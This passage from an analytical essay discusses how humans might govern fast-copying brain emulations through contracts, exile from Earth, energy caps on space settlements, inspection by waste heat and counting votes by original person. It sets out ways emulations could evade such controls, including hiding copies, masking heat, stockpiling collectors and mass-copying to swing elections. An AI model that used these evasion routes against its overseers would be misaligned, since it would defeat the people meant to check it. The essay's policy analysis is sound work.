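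These times are long compared with the year or two that Hanson expects the emulation era to last. After two years, the faster-growing breakers would still make up only about 0.4 per cent of the population. But if they started as one copy in a thousand, they would equal the copies that keep their contracts in number after twenty months. Catching early breakers therefore matters much more than catching later ones, provided penalties arrive quickly enough to deter a fast mind.

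Hanson proposes cutting off credit to the families of copies that break their contracts. If losing credit hurts a family more than meeting its duties does, the families that keep their word will grow faster. This should work well for unpaid loans, because other lenders will care whether a family repays. But it may not protect Ana, because a bank run by emulations has no obvious reason to refuse a family that always repays its bankers and steals only from humans. The stolen money might even make the family a safer borrower.

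Humans could link the two by writing their protection into the loans. Many loan agreements today include a cross-default clause, which treats a default on one debt as a default on the others. A similar clause could treat theft from any human as a default on all of the family's debts. Humans would have the most power to insist on this at the start, when they own most of the money that emulations need to borrow.

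### Emma's consent

A cautious lender might want to test Vera before making a million copies of her. To be about 95 per cent confident that her chance of breach is below one in a million, the lender would need roughly three million separate trials without a breach. Vera would also have to believe that each temptation to breach was real, since she might behave well if she knew she was being tested.

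This is how the company in Bradley and Saad's story treats Emma. Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs her, including deception, confinement and exploitation, and they doubt that her consent could excuse any of this. Emma can't agree in advance to the process that shapes her values, because she has no settled values yet on which to base a decision. Her consent would also need to be informed, but the tests work only if the company deceives her. And since her mind changes so much, her agreement at one point doesn't show that she would still agree later.

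Vera is better off than Emma on the first point, because she is an adult who can read the contract and turn it down. The other points still apply. She can't know what a century of legal work at high speed will be like, and a copy that has done fifty years of it may want something she never considered. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, recommend a training period before the first human scan, so that volunteers with doubts can drop out in time. They worry that a volunteer might regret the decision when ethical rules no longer allow anyone to switch the emulation off.

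Bradley and Saad don't think benefits to a copy cancel wrongs done to it, even if, as a lender might argue, the copy gains overall because it would rather exist on these terms than not exist. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. They also discuss minds designed to enjoy serving, and argue that these minds should have a chance to reflect on their values and change them. A commenter on Caplan's post had suggested copying people who already enjoy servitude. Those copies wouldn't have to be designed to enjoy it, but they would still need that chance.

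The objection is strongest against terms that a copy can never escape. A lender could largely answer it by asking each copy to confirm the contract after it wakes up, as a new company can adopt its founders' agreements. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy could have a subjective week to decide in about ten minutes. Copies that refused could retire. In the Slate Star Codex example, $10 in bonds pays for retirement at a thousandth of human speed, so if 1 per cent of a million copies refused, retiring them would cost $100,000. Confirmation wouldn't suit copies that exist for only an hour. It would also leave humans with no leverage over the copies that refused, though retirees running that slowly with $10 each are unlikely to be much of a threat.

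An employer could still cheat by choosing when to ask for a copy's consent. Emma's makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday. An employer with a library of Vera's saved states could likewise look for the mood in which she agrees to anything, and start every copy from there. To prevent this, Vera could specify in her contract the saved state from which all her copies must start, and require that each copy have an independent adviser before it decides. The adviser would have to think as fast as the copy, so it would almost certainly be another emulation.

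## Requiring emulations to leave Earth

Humans could also write a duty to leave Earth into the contract a person signs before being scanned. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed something close to this in *The Age of Robots* (1993). In his forecast, robot companies do all the work by about 2050 and humans live on taxes from them. The companies have laws built into their software, but a person who replaced body and brain with machinery would have no such laws and could become seriously dangerous. Moravec thought that a ban would drive people to convert in secret, and that without any rules converted humans might trample the planet, perhaps by accident.

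Moravec's compromise lets people improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broadly human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up police protection, public income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they get a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable home in space, and no law binds them after that. He calls people who accept these terms "Exes". He adds that voters might let an emigrant leave one copy behind, psychologically altered to prefer staying.

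That exception points to a problem with exiling software. If Vera, the emulated lawyer, agrees to leave, her arrival on the Moon doesn't show that every copy of her has left Earth. Her promise also may not bind copies made after she gave it.

Still, a deal that people accept before the scan has a better legal footing than banishment by decree. In *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that Congress can't take citizenship from a person who hasn't voluntarily given it up. If the law treated the emulated Vera as the same person who was scanned, she would remain a citizen until she renounced it. An emulation made from a stolen file would not have renounced its citizenship.

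### Two jurisdictions

In a milder version of the proposal, humans would govern Earth, emulations would govern everywhere else, and the two would deal with each other as citizens of different countries do. Emulations could visit, work and trade on Earth under conditions that humans set, but they couldn't vote or hold office there. A billion copies of Vera could then vote in their own territory without outvoting the humans on Earth.

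Visits to Earth would need unusual border rules. Vera could travel by sending her file to a computer on Earth. At 1,000 times human speed, a one-day visa would give her nearly three subjective years, so humans might insist that visitors run at human speed. When the visa expired, her host would send the file back and delete the local copy. Border officials would have to make sure that nobody had kept another copy.

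Other writers have proposed similar plans for different reasons. The plan in *vision of a positive singularity* is modeled on fishing rights. Communities that have fished the same way for centuries often keep first claim to the catch, with more efficient methods barred from their waters. Biological humans could hold Earth in the same way, while uploads flew starships that accelerate too hard for living passengers. *Sanctuary for Humans* argues that people alive today have a selfish reason to oppose any future without biological humans, so promising them all a refuge would let them judge the alternatives with less bias. The refuge would take up one planet or solar system.

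Russell Wallace suggested an earlier plan, "Domain Protection", during the 2006 debate that Hanson and Hughes published. Wallace didn't want to rely on a monolithic government to legislate away the dangers of uploading. As Hughes understood the plan, a friendly AI in control of the world would set up separate regions for uploads and original humans and stop either group from interfering with the other.

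Hughes objected that there are sometimes good reasons to invade a country, such as when it threatens others or violates human rights. Under a strict rule against interference, humans would have to leave Hanson's pirates alone with their millions of tortured copies, as long as the pirates stayed in the right region. Hughes also asked who would enforce the border. An AI strong enough to do it would be as monolithic as any government, and people would be living under a monarch and hoping for a kind one unless they could replace it, in which case it would be part of a global democracy.

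It is also hard to define interference. A critic of *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a later scheme of separate utopias, imagines a man called Bob who wishes nobody any harm. But Bob wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Only a set of rules written by humans protects Steve, and the AI looking for a gap in them is cleverer than the people who wrote them. A treaty with emulations would have the same weakness. It might forbid attacks but not shading the Earth, paying for election campaigns or persuading a million people to emigrate.

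### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

Under present law, humans can't give emulations the rest of the solar system, because no government owns it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars members from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body. It also makes each country responsible for authorising and continually supervising what its companies do in space. The country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew. If an American firm sent Vera to the Moon in an American-registered craft, she would still be under American law, whether a court counted her as crew or equipment. The freedom from all law that Moravec describes would therefore break the treaty, and governments would probably have to amend or replace it to create a separate jurisdiction for emulations.

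The treaty leaves much else open. It doesn't specify whether an emulation is a person or clearly settle who owns extracted minerals. The United States and Luxembourg let their companies keep what they extract. The treaty bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies, but not ordinary weapons in open space. An emulation state that had never joined would not be bound as a member. A country that has joined can leave on a year's notice, during which emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would have the equivalent of a thousand years to prepare.

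### The price of leaving Earth alone

Earth catches about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output, according to *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If emulations eventually collected all the other sunlight, leaving Earth its share would reduce their energy supply by about the same fraction. If they split the loss in proportion to income, a copy of Vera earning $6,000 a year would owe less than a thousandth of a cent a year.

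Emulations also have little use for air, soil and much else that makes Earth valuable to people. Moravec points out that the sunlit vacuum of space kills living things but suits electronics and machinery. In 1994 Hanson described an emulation with a body 7 millimetres tall and a brain that runs about 260 times faster than a human's on 16 watts. A billion of these would draw 16 gigawatts. In space, at Earth's distance from the Sun, they would need about 47 square kilometres of solar panels at 25 per cent efficiency and about 35 square kilometres of room-temperature radiators to shed the heat.

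Waste heat gives humans their own reason to want the emulations' industry off Earth. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that doubled every month along with Hanson's emulation economy, it would reach 1,280 terawatts after six months. Unless the power came from sunlight that Earth absorbs anyway, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. After thirteen months, power use would nearly equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

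Yudkowsky thinks humans wouldn't be safe merely because sparing them would take few resources. The businessman Bernard Arnault has about $170 billion and can afford to send you $77, roughly half a billionth of that, but he won't unless he wants to. Yudkowsky adds that if powerful minds did want humans to live, they wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs around 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth.

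Yudkowsky is writing about superintelligences that don't care about people at all. Emulations would start out caring about some people, and even a weak preference could be enough to spare Earth because they would give up so little. Rich countries give about a third of 1 per cent of their national income in foreign aid, which is several million times the share of the Sun's output needed to spare Earth's sunlight. But if 999 copy families left Earth alone and one did not, somebody would still have to stop that one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, some of whom stop working after they have earned a million dollars while others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

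Emulations might want the Sun's mass for building computers, as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Taking it apart would leave Earth dark, but fusion-powered lamps that wasted no energy could match Earth's present sunlight for five billion years using about one part in 46 billion of the Sun's mass. One reader who commented on the piece expected any vaguely democratic system to leave the Sun alone, because most people would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. But if humans governed only Earth, they would have no vote on what happened to the Sun.

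### Leaving while it is still expensive

Emulations that already used the whole Sun would lose half a billionth of their energy by leaving Earth. At first, though, their factories, power stations and customers are all on Earth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer for each of Vera's copies weighs 10 kilograms, lasts three years and costs $1,500 a kilogram to launch. The launch raises the yearly cost of running each copy from $5,000 to $10,000. Vera still wants $1,000 above cost, so copying stops when the wage falls to $11,000, and the clients' $10.1 million pays for 918 lawyers instead of 1,683.

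Requiring emulations to leave Earth works like a tax of $5,000 on each copy, except that the money goes to rocket companies instead of people like Ben, who has lost his job. An employer who hid a copy on Earth would save $5,000 a year. A country that let emulations stay could undercut the countries that sent them away, like one of Hanson's free wage zones.

Launch costs would matter less once factories in space could build computers from local material. Moravec expects that a small "seed" colony could turn an asteroid into a factory of almost any size. But even if the emulations' energy use doubled every month, it would take about 44 months to grow from 20 terawatts to the Sun's full output. After two years of doubling, when Hanson's emulation era may already be over, the sunlight reaching Earth would still equal about one two-thousandth of the energy emulations used. That is roughly a million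 times Earth's share of the Sun's full output, the figure that makes leaving Earth seem a small sacrifice for emulations.

Timing also makes enforcement difficult. In the first months, humans control the armies and power stations and could insist on departure, but leaving is then most expensive for emulations. By the time it becomes cheap, humans may no longer be able to make anyone go. Moravec's severance payment helps by having the public cover the early cost. It would have to go to each original person, not each copy, or Vera could make a million copies and the public would owe $15 billion for their launches alone.

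Emulations could also come back. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that they could travel long distances over ordinary communication lines, and assumed that storing a brain takes about 10^15 bits. A link that carries a gigabit a second would need eleven and a half days to bring one emulation home from the Moon, while its colleagues lived through almost 32 subjective years. A link a thousand times faster would need 17 minutes. Once on Earth, the emulation would need only the owner of a suitable computer who was willing to host it. Inspectors would therefore have to search Earth's computers for illegal residents, just as Hughes's labour inspectors would have to search them for underpaid workers.

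### Distance for fast minds

Hanson also thought that communication delays would make Earth feel bigger to fast emulations and make space seem slower and more forbidding to settle. The table shows how long a message takes to arrive, both in calendar time and as experienced by an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Message from where the emulation is on Earth to | Calendar time | Subjective time |
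|---|---|---|
| the other side of the world, by optical fibre | 0.1 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 23 to 37 days |
| the nearest star | 4.25 years | 4,250 years |

A reply takes twice as long as a one-way message, plus the time to think of it. Comfortable conversation needs a reply within about a fifth of a subjective second, so the other speaker must be within 30 kilometres. Fast emulations would therefore want to live close together, and the first few to leave would be cut off from almost everyone they worked with. But a whole city of them could fit within 30 kilometres in orbit, so the delay is a much weaker reason against everybody leaving together.

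Moving emulations to the Moon would hardly affect their dealings with humans. A fast emulation already waits almost 17 subjective hours while a human thinks for one minute, and the distance to the Moon would add only 43 subjective minutes. The Moon would suit both sides far better than Mars, though Moravec suspected that humans would bar from it any companies that might change how it looks.

Emulations spread beyond the Moon would have trouble governing each other. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* considers minds running a million times faster than humans. Reaching a distant website would take them a subjective day or two, so they would have to keep their own copy of most of the internet. The paper compares delays on this scale to those in the Roman Empire and in America before the Civil War. At only 1,000 times human speed, a government on the Moon would face similar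 delays in dealing with Mars. That government might sign a treaty with humans in good faith and not learn for two subjective weeks that a settlement on Mars had broken the treaty.

### Hanson's objection to banishment

Hanson advised against banishing uploads to "space, the seas, or the attic", relying on shared institutions and friendships to keep the peace. Sending emulations away from Earth would weaken both. Emulations would also have less reason to fear being robbed next, because robbing humans who live under a separate law on a separate planet sets much less of a precedent at home. Ana, who lives on her investments, would become a foreign shareholder in most of the firms she had invested in, and would be easy to single out.

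One could reply that the separated groups in Hanson's examples of violence mostly lived side by side. Neighbouring countries quarrel over land that both can use, while distant ones seldom go to war with each other. Emulations in the asteroid belt might want nothing that humans have.

But in space the side farther from Earth has a military advantage. Lifting a kilogram clear of Earth's gravity takes about 22 times as much energy as lifting it clear of the Moon's. A thousand tonnes of metal thrown from the Moon would reach Earth at about 11 kilometres a second, with roughly the energy of the Hiroshima bomb before the air slowed it. It might take three days to arrive, which would give the attackers eight subjective years to plan their next move. In *Dark Skies*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that expansion into space will make human survival less likely, according to a largely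 unsympathetic review by Roy (2020) that credits him with a few good points. Yet a world that tried to keep every powerful mind on Earth would need strict and permanent control over who could launch anything.

Departure would also end human supervision. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Moravec imagined a company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In *The Age of Robots*, he expected the laws built into such machines to matter less and less as the machines redesigned themselves without human voters to direct them. Former humans would start without any built-in laws.

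Moravec still expected most Exes to behave well, since few people would choose to become psychopaths. Exes could remember their dealings with billions of others, so a cheat would struggle to find partners. This gives Exes a good reason to be honest with each other, but it protects humans only if other Exes think less of an Ex who harms humans. Moravec also expected that in space, anyone who failed to keep up would probably be "eaten", meaning that another would use their materials and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He thought this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth late.

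Moravec also did not think Earth would be safe indefinitely. In a passage from his later book *Robot*, which Jim Fehlinger quoted on a mailing list in 2001, he wrote that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something from outside would eventually "come back to bite". He suggested that Earth's law-abiding robot companies take on planetary defence. Humans would then have to keep machines on Earth strong enough to fight the minds they had sent away, and would depend on those machines staying loyal.

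### Whether humans would look wasteful

Emulations could keep their human values and still decide that humans use too many resources. The sunlight reaching Earth is about 22 megawatts for each living person. Converted to electricity at 25 per cent efficiency, one person's share would run about 340,000 of Hanson's tiny emulations. Together they would live 88 million subjective years for every year the human lives. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that can get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources.

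An emulation needn't be cruel to be troubled by reserving Earth for humans. Suppose a valley of a thousand people uses enough water to keep a million people alive downstream. The neighbours would probably leave the valley alone in a wet year, but in a drought many decent people would want to make it share, whatever the old treaties said about its river. Emulations that thought this way might not kill anybody, but they could press humans to have fewer children, or offer to upload them and use the sunlight for something else.

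The comparison fails if the people downstream don't exist yet. Hanson would still count the missing emulations against leaving Earth as it is, just as he counted Vera's missing copies against a wage floor. For Hughes, nobody is wronged if Earth's sunlight keeps falling on forests. An emulation scanned from someone who shared his view would probably agree at first. On this view, the argument has force only if existing emulations are short of energy, which is unlikely while most of the Sun's output goes unused. For a strict utilitarian, however, unused sunlight elsewhere is no reason to spare Earth's, since using both would support more lives.

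Most people aren't strict utilitarians. They look after ageing parents without asking whether the money would buy more happiness elsewhere. They pay to protect rare animals, and some countries keep royal families that couldn't force them to. Emulations could spare humans out of similar habits, or out of gratitude to the people who made them. They would also have closer family ties to humans than an AI built from scratch, because the first emulations would have siblings and children still living on Earth.

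Copying might preserve these ties for longer than ordinary descent would. An emulation restored from a file saved on the day of its scan would remember being with its family that morning, whereas an emigrant's great-grandchild has only heard about the old country. Employers who restarted workers from early files would keep producing emulations that missed someone on Earth. But they would have a reason to choose files from people who missed nobody, since those workers would be less distracted. Under separate jurisdictions, humans would have no say in which files employers used.

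## Requiring settlements to limit their growth

Humans who let emulations leave Earth could still require the settlements to stay within a fixed budget of energy and material. Ulrich's essay for the Carboncopies Foundation, *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, lists electricity, material for hardware, and surroundings that won't melt a chip as things an emulation would still need. He thinks emulations could get these from asteroid mining and solar arrays without harming Earth. He also expects that they won't let the needs of people who stay biological hold them back.

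Ulrich sets no limit on how much the emulations may take. That would matter little for an economy growing at today's pace, because the supply would be nearly endless.

### Forty-four doublings

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, roughly 19 trillion times what humanity now uses. Energy use would reach that level after only about 44 doublings. The table assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as the economy.

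| Energy use doubles every | Time to reach one-eighth of the Sun's output | Time from there to all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | about 1,000 years | 73 years |
| 15 years | 617 years | 45 years |
| 2 months | 6 years 10 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 3 years 5 months | 3 months |
| 2 weeks | 1 year 7 months | 6 weeks |

The first row uses the growth rate of American energy use since 1650, which *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011) puts at 2.9 per cent a year. The second uses the growth rate of today's world economy, and the fourth uses Hanson's working estimate for emulations. The starting point makes little difference to the results. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* cites an estimate that the world's solar panels now absorb about 1,200 gigawatts, and starting from this far smaller figure adds only four doublings.

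Within a month of using the whole Sun, the emulations would need a second one, and the nearest other star is more than four light years away. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's calculation that 10,000 years of growth at today's rate would multiply the economy by 10^200, though our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow that much in less than 56 years.

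Growth in energy use therefore has to stop soon after it speeds up, with or without an agreement. A legal limit could stop it before settlements use all of the Sun's output. Without one, the last doubling takes half of that output in a month, and Earth's sunlight would then be among the little energy left for a settlement that wanted more. Slowing growth isn't enough, since doubling every two months instead of every month only moves the point at which growth must stop from under four years away to a little over seven.

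### Where to set the ceiling

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, make the most exact proposal, which is to open one-eighth of the solar system to development and leave the rest alone. They chose an eighth because people tend not to notice exponential growth until it is nearly over, and an economy using an eighth of the resources is still three doublings away from using them all. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, those doublings would take about 60 years, and people could use that time to build an economy that no longer expands. They argue that the limit would hardly restrict development at first, because an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

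However, a factor of a million is only 20 doublings, and with monthly doubling the 60 years of warning shrink to three months. For fast emulations that is still 250 subjective years, which may be plenty of time to reorganise an economy, but humans would have to notice the problem, negotiate and act within those three months.

The ceiling is also negotiable. According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis and Milligan would consider letting a large population on Mars use more than an eighth of the planet if another part of the solar system got more protection. That seems reasonable for human settlers, but a population that doubled every month would soon ask for another increase.

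Other proposals control the timing. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests agreements that take effect only when, say, the space economy reaches 1 per cent of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled monthly and Earth's stood still, the two would be equal in less than seven months. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* discusses releasing a tenth of space resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. One reader objected that people could clone themselves to claim more shares, and the author suggested treating all the clones as one claimant. For emulations, that would mean one share per copy family. But a century is 100,000 subjective years for a fast emulation, and few treaties could survive the impatience caused by such a long wait.

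Waste heat would set a far lower limit for industry that stays on Earth. The forum thread *Does the world really need 'more power'?* calculates that about 2,000 terawatts of it would cause one degree of warming.

### What an inspector could see

Nearly all the energy a settlement uses ends up as heat, which it has to radiate into space. Telescopes can detect this heat from very far away. In the 1990s, astronomers surveyed 230 nearby Sun-like stars for matter that absorbed starlight and re-emitted it at about room temperature. They found that such matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light. If astronomers can put an upper bound on energy use around other stars, inspectors in the same solar system should be able to measure a settlement's use quite closely.

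A settlement could try to hide by pointing its radiators away from the inspectors, who would then need telescopes on several sides of it. It could also run the radiators colder, but halving their absolute temperature would require 16 times the area to shed the same heat, and inspectors could detect the starlight that such a large structure blocks.

Population is much harder to measure than energy use. A thousand emulations at human speed give off about as much heat as one emulation running 1,000 times faster. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that from space, a computer running one kind of mind probably looks the same as a computer running another. Enforcing a population limit would therefore require inspectors inside the machines. An energy limit could be enforced without them, though the population could keep growing as hardware became more efficient.

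Inspectors also can't detect switched-off equipment by measuring heat. A settlement could obey its limit for years while stockpiling solar collectors, then unfold them all in a week. Inspectors would have to count factories and collectors as well as watts. One way is to license the equipment before anyone builds it. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan for Earth in which governments auction permits for new computers and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens.

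### The gain from one more collector

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 settlements share an eighth of the Sun's output equally. One more unit of energy is worth 1 to the settlement that takes it. Taking it does harm worth 2, through lost reserves, extra shade and a higher risk of collisions, and this harm falls equally on all the settlements. A settlement that exceeds its limit by one unit therefore gains 1 and loses only 0.02. If all 100 do it, each gains 1 and loses 2. With these numbers, a settlement gains by breaking its limit whenever there are more than two settlements.

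Earth orbit already has a mild form of this problem, because each new satellite benefits its operator but raises everyone's risk of collision. Silicon Flatirons Center's *Challenges in Sustaining Space as a Resource* (2026) describes unprecedented numbers of launches and growing congestion. The Hoover Institution (2026) recommends persistent tracking from the ground and space, and shared international standards.

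Settlements that expect growth to end have a stronger reason to cheat than satellite operators do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a country that makes a temporary lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources while it is still ahead. Similarly, if a settlement held 2 per cent of the sunlight and its neighbours held 1 per cent each once all of it had been claimed, that settlement might stay twice as rich as they were for as long as the Sun shone.

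### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models where such a race leads if it spreads from star to star. Hanson wanted to know what a wave of alien settlers would leave behind and whether one might already have passed Earth, but the model applies equally to our descendants.

Hanson's settlers travel in "seeds", craft that land at a star, build an economy from its resources and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it, because he doubted that anybody could enforce a claim against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also assumed that all settlers have the same technology, which no longer improves, but want different things. Each colony acts independently, and the process continues long enough for those differences to matter.

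Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new ones. If a seed travels a distance x, and a time T passes between its parent's landing and its own, the frontier advances at a speed of x/T.

Suppose N/A is 2 at the frontier. Some settlers could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther. They would lose more seeds, but their line would survive as long as N/A didn't fall below 1, and it would claim the next stars before settlers who had kept the safer margin arrived. Settlers can keep trading margin for speed until nobody has any margin left. The frontier then belongs to whoever achieves the highest x/T with N/A equal to 1, so an average of one of the seeds a colony launches survives.

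These settlers would put enormous resources into making seeds tougher. Suppose the risk of destruction is the same in every light year, and one seed in a trillion survives the trip. Halving the risk per light year raises the chance of survival to one in a million. A colony could then send a million tougher seeds instead of a trillion plain ones and expect the same number to arrive, so it could put up to a million times as many resources into each seed.

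Anything a frontier colony uses for comfort or saves for later residents slows its descendants down, so the settlers who remain at the frontier are those who put almost everything into going faster. Hanson compared them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because they skip resources that take too long to exploit.

Settlers who followed Elvis and Milligan's rule would do badly in this race, even though it would slow them only slightly. Suppose an unrestricted colony launches a trillion seeds and spends as long at each star as its seeds spend in flight. A colony that used only an eighth of its star's resources would launch 125 billion. It would have to choose targets about 7.5 per cent closer for one seed to survive, so its frontier would advance about 4 per cent more slowly. By the time the unrestricted settlers had crossed 100,000 light years, roughly the width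 of the galaxy, the restricted ones would be almost 4,000 light years behind, with only leftover resources to use.

Shulman lists this outcome among the dangers of unrestrained competition between emulations. Hanson (2008) was cautious about it, giving his assumptions in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

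Two objections suggest the damage would be smaller than expected. Wei Dai suggested to Hanson in 1998 that the pressure would affect large regions only at their borders and might leave their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted this would last but said somebody would have to model it. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If one craft could fly most of the way in a single trip, there would be few generations and much less selection. Hanson's 2008 chapter explicitly assumes that no such craft exists.

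Hanson also noticed that colonies far behind the frontier could leave a few settlers in place with almost no loss of speed. Those settlers could keep their star, because he expected that conquering an occupied star would take more resources than it was worth. A rule that applied only after the frontier had moved on would therefore be easy to obey, but it would protect only the resources that the first wave hadn't used up.

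People alive today have little to fear from the race to settle other stars. If the frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light, it would be only four light years away after 40 years, when Ana, the human investor, turned 80. The danger to her comes in the first four years, while the settlements are still dividing up the Sun.

### Catching a violator in time

Hanson's assumption that nobody can enforce a claim is much weaker inside the solar system, because news can cross the system in hours. If one of the 100 settlements in the earlier example started doubling its energy use every month while the others kept to their limits, it would overtake the other 99 combined after a little more than six and a half months. Fast emulations would have about 550 subjective years to notice and respond.

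If there were only ten settlements, each would bear more of the harm it caused and have less reason to cheat. But a settlement that cheated would start out bigger and overtake the other nine combined in just over three months. A limit might be easiest to maintain if there were few enough settlements to watch each other, but none came close to matching the others combined.

The penalty for exceeding the limit has to stop the growth. If a settlement doubles every month, a fine equal to a month's output sets it back by only about a month. Other settlements could refuse to trade with it or destroy its extra collectors, which would be large, thin and probably easy to damage. If they exceeded their own limits instead, they might keep up, but the limits would no longer be in force.

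The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a useful comparison because it also depends on measuring what people release into a shared space. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. They had affordable substitutes, a fund helped poorer countries to switch, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

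Even so, somebody violated the treaty. It had ended legal production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, in 2010, but after 2012 annual emissions rose by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and a year later traced 40 to 60 per cent of it to eastern China, using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because much of the world has no stations nearby. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 annual global emissions had fallen about 18,000 tonnes below their average for 2014 to 2018.

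The Montreal Protocol has worked about as well as any commons treaty, yet exposing illegal production of CFC-11 took more than five years. The delay did limited damage because illegal CFC-11 factories don't double in number every month. A settlement that doubled its energy use monthly could go from 20 terawatts to the Sun's entire output in less than five years. Inspectors would need to watch settlements continuously and from every direction, and the parties would need to agree on a penalty in advance.

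### Rules that leave with the ship

Between stars, even continuous monitoring would reveal violations too late. Alpha Centauri A, a star a little brighter than the Sun, is about 4.4 light years away. A settlement there that began by using 20 terawatts of power and doubled its use every month would be using the star's entire output after 45 months. News of its first violation would reach the Sun seven months later.

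Hanson thought that a central power could control departures while its own economy was growing and innovating quickly, because later and better ships could overrun anyone who left without permission. A ship travelling to Alpha Centauri at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 440 years. A police ship that left a century later at 2 per cent would arrive about 120 years before it. Once technology stops improving, both ships would fly at the same top speed and the police would never catch up. A growth limit at home could make this happen sooner, since settlements that can't expand may have less to spend on better ships. The limit could also give settlements a reason to leave earlier, because in Hanson's model settlers at the frontier launch seeds only once growth at home starts to slow.

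Forethought concludes that enforcers have to travel with the settlers. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" strong enough to overpower the colony it helped to found. The nightwatchman would stop any new probe that lacked a copy of it or broke rules against wasteful racing. Forethought admits that a bad rulebook could become permanent and that a single bug could affect every colony. Using different designs would reduce the risk of a shared bug but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

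Any such rule has to be in place before the first probe leaves. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that governments may find it easiest to agree on matters that aren't yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. With monthly doubling, settlement could become urgent within a few years.

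## One vote per original person and limits on enhancement

A government would have to pass any taxes, copying limits or settlement treaties, and the emulations living under that government would want a say in it. Democracies give each person one vote, which works because people are easy to count and slow to multiply. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt there is any clear answer to how many persons make up an AI system that can copy itself and merge the copies, and emulations would raise the same problem.

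Suppose a town has 1,000 human voters and 100 emulated ones, including Vera, the emulated lawyer. Everybody except Vera wants a tax on copies. If each running mind has a vote, Vera can win by making 1,099 copies of herself, which gives her 1,100 votes against 1,099. Running the copies for the hour it takes to vote costs about $630, at $5,000 a year each. In a country with 100 million voters, the same trick would cost about $57 million, far less than an American presidential campaign.

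Copying could swing elections even if nobody planned it. Vera's trade alone might employ 1,683 copies of her, and if Tomas's cheaper copies then replaced them, the election result could change without any voter changing their mind. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. They conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

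The simplest change is to give emulations no vote. Bradley and Saad count this among the wrongs done to Emma, the emulation in their story, who has much the same interest in politics as a human adult but no say over the rules she lives under. Her makers don't even let her form political opinions, in case they annoy customers. On the other hand, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. The right to vote seems to be the clearest example of such a right.

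Giving AI systems a fraction of a vote doesn't help much. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers giving a system 15 per cent of a vote if there is a 15 per cent chance that it deserves full rights. He rejects the idea because a system that deserved full rights would be a second-class citizen, and one that didn't could still wreak havoc. In Vera's town, this rule would raise the price of the election from $630 to about $3,900.

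### Counting originals

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, proposes allocating one vote to each biological person who was scanned. If the scan destroys the brain, the emulation inherits that person's vote. If the original survives, the person, the emulation and any later copies share the vote. Vera and her 1,099 copies would have one vote between them, and the tax would pass by 1,099 to 1.

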